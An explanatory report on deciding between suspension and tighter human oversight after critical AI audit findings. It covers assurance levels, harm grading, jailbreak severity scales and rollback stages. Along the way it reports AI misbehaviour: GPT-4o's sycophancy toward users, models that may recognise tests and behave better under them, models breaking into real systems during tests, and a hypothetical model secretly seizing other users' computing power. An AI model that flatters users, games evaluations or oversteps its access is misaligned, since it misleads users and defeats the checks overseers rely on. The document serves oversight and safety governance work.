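# When to suspend an AI system, and when to tighten human oversight, after a critical audit finding

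## What has to be decided when an audit finds a serious fault in a running AI system?

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of the organisation running it, against stated requirements. These may come from a law, a technical standard, a contract or the organisation's own published policy. The auditors, who did not build what they are checking, test the system, read records and interview staff. When the system or organisation falls short of what someone required or claimed, they record a finding. Many findings can go on a list of repairs. A finding is critical if the fault is so serious that the system cannot keep running unchanged while engineers repair it. Whoever is in charge then has to decide how bad the fault is, what to do with the system in the meantime, and whom to tell.

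Two organisations usually share the problem. The provider develops the system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer uses it in its own work. The deployer can normally stop using the system but cannot repair it, while the provider can repair it but may know little about the people it affects.

A hypothetical benefits office, the deployer, receives 6,000 claims a week. A screening system bought from a software company approves 3,000, refuses 2,000 and passes 1,000 to caseworkers. An outside auditor draws 400 refused claims at random, has experienced caseworkers decide them again, and finds that 36, or 9 per cent, were valid. If the sample is fair, the office is refusing about 180 people a week who are entitled to the money, though sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from roughly 120 to 240.

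### Who audits, and what they can see

Internal auditors are employees who report to the board, not to the managers whose work they check. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes such a team for companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. At least in principle, the team has unrestricted access to records, systems and staff, which few outsiders come close to getting. But credibility is a problem, because the team belongs to the company it judges, and auditors recruited from the safety staff may end up checking controls they recently helped to design.

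An outside audit firm looks more independent and brings methods from other industries. But it knows less about its client's technology, and it has a conflict of interest if it also sells consultancy to that client. Gomez and colleagues favour a mix in which an internal chief auditor brings in outside specialists and decides who sees the most sensitive material.

Independent model evaluators, such as the non-profit organisations METR and Apollo Research, test AI models for dangerous abilities or deceptive behaviour. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, presents this work as a way to confirm safety claims, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes it similarly. Confirming a claim is a narrower task than looking for whatever may be wrong. Most evaluators also get only "black-box" access, meaning they can send a model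 inputs and read its outputs, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). "Grey-box" access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the intermediate reasoning it writes out. "White-box" access includes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour.

Governments also test models. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the mission of Britain's AI Security Institute as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are. Brundage and colleagues report that the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety issues before release that developers then addressed. This testing is different from checking how a benefits office uses such a model.

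An auditor's access limits what they can find. An auditor who reads only the benefits office's policies will learn that a caseworker checks every refusal. Interviews and system logs might show that the check takes eleven seconds. Gomez and colleagues call interviews, walkthroughs and incident records "operational" information, and argue that only this information reveals gaps between documented procedure and actual practice. The system itself can also limit what an auditor finds. *Can AI be Auditable?*, a 2025 paper, ties auditability to whether data, decisions and processes are available, accessible and traceable. If the office never recorded why the system refused a claim, an auditor cannot recover the reason even with full access.

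### Findings, incidents and failed controls

A finding is a documented gap between what an audit or test observed and what someone required or claimed. An incident is an event in which a system caused or nearly caused harm. Either can occur without the other. An evaluator who gets a model to write working attack code in a closed test has a finding but no incident. If a driverless car hits a pedestrian, that is an incident even if nobody has audited the car. The benefits office has both, because its 36 wrongful refusals were incidents when they happened, though nobody had recorded them as such. The distinction matters because a rule that requires notice of incidents may not cover a finding about a fault that hasn't yet harmed anyone.

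It also matters whether the fault lies in the AI system or in its controls. Gomez and colleagues divide audits into three levels. Model-level audits look for faults in the AI system by examining how the model behaves. The other two levels look for faults in its controls. System-level audits examine safeguards such as access controls, monitoring and incident response, and governance-level audits examine who may decide what. Gomez and colleagues give the 2017 data breach at Equifax as an example of a control failure. The credit agency had risk registers and incident-handling policies on file but left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

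Suppose the benefits auditor finds both kinds of fault: the system refuses valid claims, and the caseworkers who should catch these errors approve refusals almost without reading them. Telling caseworkers to check refusals would then rely on a control that has already failed. An auditor who had tested only the software would have missed the caseworkers' failure, while one who had examined only their checks would know that errors could go uncorrected but not how often the system makes them.

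### Three linked decisions

The office has to grade how serious the finding is. Formal scales exist, but any scale requires facts that the audit has only partly supplied, such as how many people the fault affects and whether anyone can undo the harm. For example, back pay makes up for a late payment but does not reverse an eviction. If 30 of the 36 wrongly refused claimants had irregular wages, the fault mainly affects people with such wages, whose risk of wrongful refusal may be far above the 9 per cent average.

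The office must next choose an interim measure, which is any restriction or added check in force between the finding and the completed repair. It could choose suspension, which means taking the system, or one of its functions, out of use temporarily and deciding later whether to bring it back. It must then decide on a fallback, which may be human staff, an older model or nothing at all. If the office's caseworkers can decide 1,500 claims a week, suspending the whole system adds 4,500 claims to the backlog each week. Suspending only the refusals, so that caseworkers decide those 2,000 claims from scratch, reduces that weekly addition to 1,500.

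The alternative to suspension is closer human oversight, in which people approve, review or watch the system's outputs and can correct or stop them. For example, a caseworker might have to approve each proposed refusal before the letter goes out. Approving a proposal is quicker than deciding a claim afresh, which makes the arrangement both attractive and dangerous. Under either measure, some residual risk will remain while the measure is in place. The measure should last until remediation is complete, which requires repairing the cause and showing that the repair works, so releasing a new software version without retesting it is not enough.

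The remaining decision is whom to tell about the finding, and by when. A responsible body is one that has a right to be told and can require action, such as a board committee, a regulator or a public safety agency. The office must also consider telling the provider, which may have sold the same system to other offices, and the claimants it has already refused, whose time to appeal may be running out.

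These decisions affect one another. Suspension prevents new wrongful refusals but does not help people the system has already refused, so suspending it promptly does not justify late notice. If the provider reported that two other offices had the same problem, the finding would be graded as more serious. Managers who grade the finding low to avoid an awkward call to the regulator will probably also weaken their own case for suspension.

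Someone needs the authority to make all these choices. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading AI companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack clear decision authority, numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

### Why a running system is harder to stop

Holding back an unreleased system mostly means lost time and revenue for its developer, while users miss out on a benefit they never had. Once a system is running, people have arranged their work around it and may be less able to work without it. The benefits office, which once had enough caseworkers for 6,000 claims a week, now has enough for 1,500 and cannot hire and train the rest by Monday.

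A running system may also be causing harm already. If the benefits office keeps its system running while it studies the fault for three more weeks, it will wrongly refuse about 540 more people, whereas a developer studying an unreleased model for that long loses only time. That seems a strong reason to act before the evidence is complete. It does not settle which action to take, because a full suspension over the same three weeks would leave 13,500 claims undecided, many from people whom the system would have paid on time.

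The evidence about a live system keeps changing. Developers can freeze an unreleased model while evaluators test it, but a live system keeps producing appeals, complaints and logs. These help the office decide, but the provider may also keep updating the system, which often does not help. Brundage and colleagues list updates during an evaluation, some of which invalidate earlier results, among the practical obstacles evaluators face. They warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. The office may therefore be deciding about a system that differs from the one its auditor tested.

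### How far to trust a finding

In a January 2026 paper with contributors from universities, evaluation organisations and policy institutes, Brundage and colleagues use the term "frontier AI auditing" only for checks by outsiders with deep but secure access to confidential material. These auditors test whether a developer's safety and security claims are true, and whether its systems and conduct meet applicable standards. They wrote that no such auditing existed yet. Existing assessments were voluntary snapshots under confidential, individually negotiated contracts. Testing rarely lasted more than a few weeks and sometimes only days. Assessors concentrated on models and seldom examined how a company was run.

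The proposal includes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which are ratings of how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. In the table, "training run" means the computation that produces a model.

| Level | Typical length and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access, written-out reasoning, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documentation | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
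| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, decision records, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
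| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They counted METR's review of a risk report by the AI company Anthropic among the first AAL-1 audits. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if serious investment began soon. The supply of auditors may now have to grow quickly. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. Their pledge is voluntary and sets no date for finishing the work.

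The assurance levels apply to reassuring and critical findings alike, but most of the paper's sample conclusions are reassuring ones, where the need for caution is clear. "We found no evidence" means little after three weeks of black-box testing. But if a short, shallow audit finds 36 valid claims that the system refused, those refusals happened, whatever else the auditor was unable to see. A low assurance level leaves open how long the fault has lasted, where else it occurs, and whether managers knew. Brundage and colleagues make a related point about evaluations in general, that the worst failure found sets only a lower bound on the worst possible harm. A provider that dismisses a critical finding because the audit was "only AAL-1" therefore overlooks that the fault may be worse than the audit could show.

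Adverse findings can still be wrong. The caseworkers who decided the 400 claims afresh may have misread the rules. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors in a draft report, which is a sensible safeguard, but the system keeps running in the meantime. They also warn of "abstraction errors", in which someone mistakes a sound result about one part of a system for a result about the whole. The office's document reader might read every payslip it receives accurately, while the next component treats a missing payslip as proof of a false claim. Tests of the reader alone would miss that fault. The provider might also have changed the refusal threshold after the auditor drew the sample. Brundage and colleagues therefore ask auditors to state the conditions on which each conclusion rests, and to downgrade the conclusion when those conditions change. A repair can change them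 too, so the parts of the system that passed the old audit may need checking again afterwards.

Outside scrutiny can also have little effect if its scope is too narrow. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, September 2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which it judges too narrow to have meaningfully changed what employers do.

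Even a sound finding may draw no visible response. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Stephen Casper and three co-authors, Belfer Center, November 2026) draws on 449 evaluation reports on frontier models and identifies 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these, or 86 per cent, the researchers could find no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding. Companies may have repaired some of those faults quietly, which the study could not have counted. Documented responses from governments were slightly more common. Of 211 adverse findings that the researchers could track, 40 had some documented influence on policy, in one case through binding action.

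## Which findings count as critical?

In fields with a longer history of auditing than AI, a finding's grade determines how quickly someone must act and who must be told.

### Grades in established auditing

Many organisations hire an outside certifier to check their management system against an ISO standard, which for AI is ISO/IEC 42001. A management system is the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run part of its work. The certifier records a nonconformity where the organisation falls short of a requirement. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the rules for certifiers, a nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's capability to achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. An organisation with a minor nonconformity can still get its first certificate if it has an acceptable plan for correcting the problem. If the nonconformity is major, the certifier must verify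 that the problem has been corrected, and must repeat the main audit if it cannot do so within six months. Certifiers can also suspend an existing certificate for serious or persistent failures.

Suspending a certificate does not stop an AI system, so the benefits office could lose its certificate and go on refusing valid claims. The grades also reflect how well an organisation manages its AI, which is only loosely related to how much harm a fault does. An office with no procedure for reviewing its system might get a major nonconformity even if every decision so far had been right. MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, proposes using its safety test results as an input to an ISO/IEC 42001 management system, which would tie the grades more closely to harm.

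Internal auditors use more varied scales, often running from low to critical. The 2024 standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, require them to rank findings by significance but let each organisation's chief auditor choose the method. Organisations commonly set a deadline for each grade and specify who receives the finding. A low finding might go to the manager concerned, who has six months to fix the problem, and a critical one to the board's audit committee within days. If managers accept a risk that the chief auditor thinks the organisation cannot tolerate, and senior management won't change that decision, the chief auditor must take the matter to the board.

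Financial auditors use a grade that suits AI safeguards well. In the United States, a fault in a listed company's financial controls is a "material weakness" if there is a reasonable possibility that a material error in the accounts would get past them, even if nobody has found an actual error. Managers who know of one must disclose it and cannot report that their controls are effective. An AI auditor could likewise grade a broken safeguard by what it might let through.

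### Seven tests for an AI finding

None of these older scales quite measures whether an AI system can keep running unchanged during a repair. Seven tests help.

The expected harm from a fault is its severity (how badly it could hurt someone) multiplied by its likelihood (how often it would) and the number of people exposed. The benefits office wrongly refuses about 180 people a week, so changing nothing during a six-month repair would mean about 4,700 more wrongful refusals. A milder fault might be tolerable for a week but critical over six months, so an auditor needs to ask how long the repair will take before grading the finding.

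The fourth test is whether the harm can be reversed, which estimates of expected harm capture badly. A medical system that gives wrong doses for an hour may leave one patient with permanent damage, yet a hundred late payments, which can be corrected, might have a higher expected harm.

The fifth test is whether harm is already occurring. If it is, the fault can clearly hurt people, and each day of delay does a known amount of harm. But proven harm can be small, and the absence of harm so far is weak evidence against a disaster that would happen once in fifty years.

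The sixth factor is whether anyone would notice the harm. When the benefits office refuses people, they get a letter and some will appeal, but job applicants whom a hiring tool ranks too low usually never find out. A fault that harms 100 people a week but is discovered in three days harms about 43 people, while one that harms five a week but stays hidden for two years harms 520.

The last test is whether other safeguards rely on the one that failed. Losing one safeguard leaves the rest intact only if they work independently, so describing them as layers, as companies often do, can be misleading. If staff review only the conversations that an automatic filter flags, they won't see the ones that a broken filter misses.

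A finding should count as critical if severe or irreversible harm is likely before the repair is finished, if moderate harm is spreading to many people who would not notice it, or if little else would stop the fault from causing a catastrophe. Adding up seven scores instead would be a mistake, because good results on five tests could cancel out terrible results on the other two.

### Grading two invented findings

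Suppose a city uses an AI system to price parking permits, and an audit finds that it misreads some vehicle documents and overcharges 2 per cent of applicants by £4. In a second case, an AI provider runs a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, with a filter that is supposed to block requests for such help. Outside testers discover that a software update five weeks ago disconnected the filter from the overnight service, which customers use to submit requests in bulk.

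| Test | Parking permits | Disconnected filter |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | £4 each | Possibly mass deaths |
| Likelihood | 2 per cent of applications | Very low, but nobody knows how low |
| People exposed | 200 of 10,000 applicants a month | The general public |
| Reversibility | Full refunds possible from payment records | None |
| Already occurring? | Yes | No sign of it |
| Would anyone notice? | Some applicants would | Probably not before an attack |
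| Do other safeguards rely on it? | No | Yes: staff review only what the filter flags |

The parking finding calls for a minor grade, a repair deadline and refunds, even though it is easy to prove and affects real people. If the repair takes two months, the city will overcharge 400 people by £1,600 in total, and it can pay all of it back. Before settling on that grade, though, the auditor should check who is being overcharged. If most of them are disabled drivers with adapted vehicles, the city may be discriminating unlawfully, and the small sums would no longer justify the low grade.

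To decide whether the filter finding is critical, the auditor has to start from what could get through. The staff who watch for misuse have had no view of the overnight service for five weeks. With both the filter and that monitoring gone, the only remaining safeguard is that the model has some training to refuse dangerous requests, and testers got past that in 3 of 50 attempts.

Suppose the repair takes three weeks, the chance that someone uses the gap for an attack in that time is one in a million, and the attack would kill 100,000 people. The expected toll is a tenth of a death. British transport planners value preventing one death at roughly £2 million, which makes the expected loss £200,000. The one-in-a-million figure is a guess, but even if it is a hundred times too high, the expected loss is £2,000, still more than the parking overcharges. The finding is critical even though nobody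 has been harmed. A critical grade doesn't oblige the provider to switch off the whole model, since closing the overnight service might be enough.

### Risk tiers and the safety margin in the EU Code

The European Union has a more formal procedure for providers of the most capable general-purpose models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out what providers who sign it must do about "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale ones such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. The Code covers models, so it would not apply to the benefits office's screening system itself.

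Under Measure 3.4, the provider estimates the probability and severity of harm for each risk. The estimate can be a single word such as "moderate", a pairing such as "unlikely" with "high impact", or ranges of percentages and euros. Under Measure 4.1, the provider defines risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, though the provider may add other measures, such as how the model tends to behave. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The provider must also explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method keeps the risk acceptable. If tiers are unsuitable for a risk, the provider may use other criteria, unless the Code itself names that risk.

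The provider must apply these criteria with a safety margin. Suppose a tier starts at 60 points on a test of dangerous ability and a model scores 54. If similar tests have produced scores up to 8 points too low, the provider should assume that the true score could be 62 and treat the tier as reached. Samwald and colleagues list three kinds of uncertainty for the margin to cover: the model may improve after the assessment, the testers may not have brought out its full ability, and people may circumvent, deactivate or subvert the safeguards.

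A finding can use up that margin. The provider with the disconnected filter presumably judged its model acceptable on the assumption that the filter worked on every route. That judgement no longer holds for the overnight service, even though the model is unchanged. Under Measure 4.2, signatories may proceed only while the risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or signatories can foresee that they soon will be, signatories must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again.

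In May 2025, Anthropic similarly brought in stricter protections for a new leading model without waiting for proof that it had crossed the company's threshold for dangerous help with weapons. An earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had tested well below that threshold but had improved on tasks that stand in for biological weapons work.

The Code's weakness is that each provider sets its own threshold, so a provider could follow every step and still choose a tier that most outsiders would find reckless. METR (2025) published a template for company frameworks, based mainly on the Code, but said it did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would have government agencies set common hazard levels for AI and publish them within six months. Agencies already set such levels for nuclear facilities and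 dangerous pathogens.

Both approaches grade the model as a whole, as do the thresholds in company frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes these thresholds as points where a system could enable serious harm without extra safeguards. The word "critical" can mislead here, because OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for its Astra model describes what the model can do. A model can receive such a rating without anyone finding a fault in it.

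### A scale for jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Evaluators report many of them, and until recently the industry had no shared way to grade one. On 30 June 2026, after a US government order had led it to suspend its model Fable 5, Anthropic proposed four criteria. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) defines them as follows:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
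- Breadth is the number of different attack tasks for which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponization is how little human effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily someone could get hold of the technique.

A fuller draft followed in July. Anthropic now adds the four scores to produce a level on a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the technique is rated CJS-0 and scoring stops. A technique that works on only one software vulnerability scores zero for breadth. A public technique gets the maximum score for discoverability, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, can score zero.

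Adding the scores can understate how serious a jailbreak is. A narrow, secret technique that gives experts a devastating new ability would score highly on one criterion and almost nothing on the others. Anthropic therefore uses the total to set a minimum level. Graders may not lower that level, but they may raise it, for example if a single output is severe enough by itself, if no repair is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse in combination with other open findings. These exceptions are sensible but leave a lot to judgement.

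The grade can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had got a model to discover the flaw before any other tool could, it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. Grades can rise just as quickly, because a confidential technique's discoverability goes from nothing to the maximum within hours if someone posts it on social media.

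Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in three older software security tools. CVSS rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10, EPSS estimates the probability that attackers will exploit it within the next thirty days, and SSVC is a decision tree for choosing how urgently to respond. Anthropic's scale combines severity and likelihood of exploitation in one number and mostly leaves out the urgency of the response. The only specific response promised in the June proposal was immediate preliminary safeguards for the most severe class of jailbreak. An ISO certifier would expect to know what each of the other grades triggers too.

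The latest proposal is a rating modelled on CVSS, which the Frontier Model Forum put forward in November. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026), the rating considers capability gains, scope and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy, which is close to Anthropic's list. None of this helps with the benefits office, where nobody is attacking the system. The scale does not measure how many people were wrongly refused or whether the harm to them can be remedied.

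### Dangerous compared with what?

Capability gain is the contentious criterion because it measures marginal risk, the risk a fault adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. The alternative is to measure absolute risk, the harm the system could help cause regardless of what other tools are available.

The jailbreak behind the Fable 5 suspension supports the marginal view. Researchers at Amazon had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Suspending Fable 5 deprived legitimate users of a useful tool, including people who look for vulnerabilities to repair them, and if Anthropic's results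 are right, it did not hinder attackers. An absolute measure would also make it hard to decide which findings to exclude, since search engines and textbooks help attackers too.

Samwald and colleagues adopt this reasoning in one part of the Code. They exempt a model from the commitment to protect it against theft if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

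But marginal reasoning fails when every company uses it. If four companies' models all give the same dangerous help once jailbroken, each company can truthfully report that closing its own gap would change nothing, because an attacker would use another company's model. All four findings then score zero and all four gaps stay open, even though closing them together would have stopped the attacker.

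The choice of baseline also matters. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, compared what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and found that the cost varied more than a hundredfold. If graders compare every finding with the easiest model to break, the least careful developer sets the standard for the rest. A defender of the marginal view could reply that the comparison should include the attacker's costs, because a tool that costs a hundred times more to misuse is hardly equivalent. That seems fair, but it requires much more testing than checking whether another model can produce the same output.

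The same fact can raise a finding's grade on one scale and lower it on another. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework* rates a technique as more severe the more models it works on. On Anthropic's scale, working on many models may lower the technique's capability gain, because it can mean that weaker models offer the same help. Both approaches make sense for their own purpose, because a technique that works on ten models is a bigger problem overall, but switching off any one of those models achieves less.

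That suggests using the two measures for different decisions. Absolute risk should determine how serious the fault is, and therefore who must be told and how urgently the industry should repair it. Marginal risk bears on whether suspending this particular system would help. For many findings, such as the refused benefit claims, the dispute doesn't arise because no other tool would have caused the same harm.

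### How grades go wrong

The people who grade a finding often have something to lose from a high grade. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that developers grade jailbreaks against rubrics that are often unpublished, and have a reason to understate them because they advertise how well their models resist attack. A written record of a serious risk might also help someone sue them later. Some reports get no visible grade. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, then called xAI, a jailbreak with evidence that the model would give step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. The incentive Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe is hard to deny, though they work in the field that finds these faults and so have an interest in others taking such reports seriously.

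They want developers to publish their rubrics and let an independent expert hear appeals. A company could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and would have to include the decision in published statistics. Later, a third party would do the grading. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, would have the American government do it instead. Government experts would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and assess its severity.

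The Fable 5 episode shows why outside grading would help a company even when its own assessment is right. Anthropic ran the comparison with other models itself, concluded that the jailbreak was minor, and in the same post proposed a scale on which the jailbreak would score low. It also reported that government testers thought its safeguards extraordinarily strong. Their view is evidence that the safeguards are strong in general, but it does not replace an independent grade of the finding.

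Small findings can also add up without anyone noticing. Suppose a provider has three independent safeguards, each of which stops 90 per cent of dangerous requests. One dangerous request in 1,000 gets past all three. If one safeguard weakens to 70 per cent, 3 in 1,000 get through, which an auditor might call a moderate finding. If all three weaken to 70 per cent, 27 in 1,000 get through. Three auditors who each examined one safeguard would report three moderate findings, even though the overall risk had grown 27-fold.

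Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, several minor nonconformities about the same requirement or issue can together amount to a major one if they point to a systemic failure. Someone has to look at all of them to notice the pattern, and the volume can be overwhelming. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Nobody can carefully grade that many, so sorting them by shared cause probably matters more than scoring them individually.

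Anthropic has at least shown that incidents can change an overall grade. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that the company raised one risk category, which includes models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions, from "very low" to "low" after its models carried out cyberattacks during tests. The change is hard to interpret because the labels don't show whether the estimated risk rose by a tenth or tenfold.

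Thin evidence usually makes a finding's grade too low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, in which case good behaviour in a test is a poor guide to behaviour in use. Searches of past records can also miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. The scan had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident.

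A random sample can miss rare failures. If a sample of *n* cases contains none, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. Suppose 200,000 requests went through the overnight service while its filter was disconnected, and staff read 300 of them at random without finding a dangerous one. The true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, or 2,000 dangerous requests. Reading 30,000 would lower the upper limit to about 20, but a single dangerous request might be enough to cause serious harm.

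The provider shouldn't wait for that reading to finish before it grades the finding. It can assign a provisional grade based on the bad end of the range and set a date to review it. Wider searches are sometimes reassuring. After the fourth incident, Anthropic extended its scan to about 481 million transcripts, used its own model Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

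## What does suspending a system involve, from the first step to its return?

Providers and deployers can restrict most systems piece by piece, so a critical finding rarely means switching everything off at once. A small restriction sometimes stops the harm without most users noticing.

### From blocking one user to shutting everything down

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written when very little public work dealt with models already in use, sorts the restrictions for frontier models into five groups: limits on who can use a model, limits on how often they can use it, limits on its abilities or features, limits on what people may use it for, and shutdown. Rollback and routing appear in the paper mainly as fallbacks for customers who lose the faulty model, but they have their own rows in the table because either can be the main interim measure.

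| Measure | What the provider or deployer does | When it suits | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Blocks some accounts, or admits only approved ones | A few identifiable people cause the harm | Attackers open new accounts or take over approved ones |
| Rate limits | Caps requests per hour or day | The harm depends on volume, as with mass disinformation | A single request can do the damage |
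| One feature off | Removes web browsing, for example | The fault lies in that feature | The fault lies in the model itself |
| Some uses barred | Forbids high-stakes uses such as medical dosing | Errors matter far more in some settings than others | The provider cannot see what its users are doing |
| Rollback | Restores an earlier version | The fault arrived with an update | The earlier version has the same fault |
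| Routing | Sends some or all requests to another model | The fault affects a recognisable kind of request | The sorting misses requests, or the other model is no better |
| Full shutdown | Takes the system out of use for everyone | The cause is unknown, or any use might be dangerous | People depend on the system and have no substitute |

The order is only rough, because the same restriction burdens some users more than others. A rate limit that a casual user never reaches could stop an emergency call centre from working. O'Brien and colleagues point out that shortening a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, would break any application whose prompts exceed the new limit.

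Providers can also combine measures. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, political opponents use agents built on a company's model to destabilise a small country's government. The company lowers users' hourly prompt limit, but exempts emergency services and energy firms that it approved in advance. In another scenario, attackers get past a model's filters faster than its provider can repair them. The provider considers keeping approved customers online, but shuts the model down for everyone because the attackers could break into the approved accounts.

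The provider with the disconnected filter could close only its overnight service if its engineers were sure the filter still worked on every other route. Otherwise, they would have to close more routes and reopen each one after checking it.

Shutdown can mean removing a model from the market, cutting power to its servers, barring its return until an independent reviewer approves, or destroying it. Destroying a model goes beyond suspension because the model cannot come back, and it would also make the fault harder to investigate.

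### How OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its ChatGPT assistant, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode.

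OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company withdrew a misbehaving model. By Sunday, staff could see the problem. Late that night they changed the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. Even a company that still has the old version may need a day to restore it, so a quick, partial measure is worth having in the meantime.

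OpenAI started the rollback before it fully understood the cause. Its early explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had together weakened the training signal that limited sycophancy. One of them rewarded responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Restoring the old version removed all the changes at once, so OpenAI did not have to identify which was responsible first, but users also lost whatever the update had improved.

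Rollback worked because the earlier version did not have the fault. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a model secretly takes over computing power meant for other users. Its developer shuts it down and refuses to bring back any earlier models until it has checked whether they would do the same.

### Four stages, and what has changed since 2023

O'Brien and colleagues divided the work around a suspension into four stages, adapted from a 2012 guide to computer security incidents by NIST, the US government's standards institute.

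In the preparation stage, the developer works out what could go wrong and sets thresholds for acting. One suggested threshold is evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless organism that takes the same skills to design. If this threshold were met, the developer would call an emergency meeting, limit the model to safety-critical customers and move everyone else to the previous generation.

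Monitoring includes repeated tests of the live model, automatic scans of its inputs and outputs, and reports from users and outside researchers. Analysts then separate real problems from false alarms. If thresholds are too low, analysts get so many alerts that they stop taking them seriously, so the paper recommends a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering outputs, and a high one for shutdown. An audit finding has already been detected, so it enters the process at the analysts' review, where someone still has to confirm and rank it.

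In the execution stage, the developer alerts the relevant agencies and companies, judges the severity, contains the harm and starts the repair. Repair can still be worthwhile when containment fails. For example, closing the account of someone who is designing a pathogen won't contain the harm if that person has already circulated the design, but the developer can still change the model so that it won't help the next person.

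The recovery stage covers the decision to restore service, remedies for customers and a review of why earlier checks missed the fault.

Some failures happen too quickly for people to meet before responding. In 2012, a software fault cost Knight Capital, an American trading firm, $440 million in under an hour. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want some restrictions to start automatically. In the scenario with the stolen computing power, the service closes to all but essential users once 3 per cent of responses draw complaints. A few hours later, at five in the morning, the head of the security team orders a full shutdown while the chief executive is asleep.

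This plan is sensible, but its illustrative cases are invented, and the real shutdowns available as examples were easy. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, before many other services depended on either.

NIST replaced the 2012 guide in 2025. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) describes this as a shift from helping organisations build a separate incident team to making incident response part of their whole security strategy.

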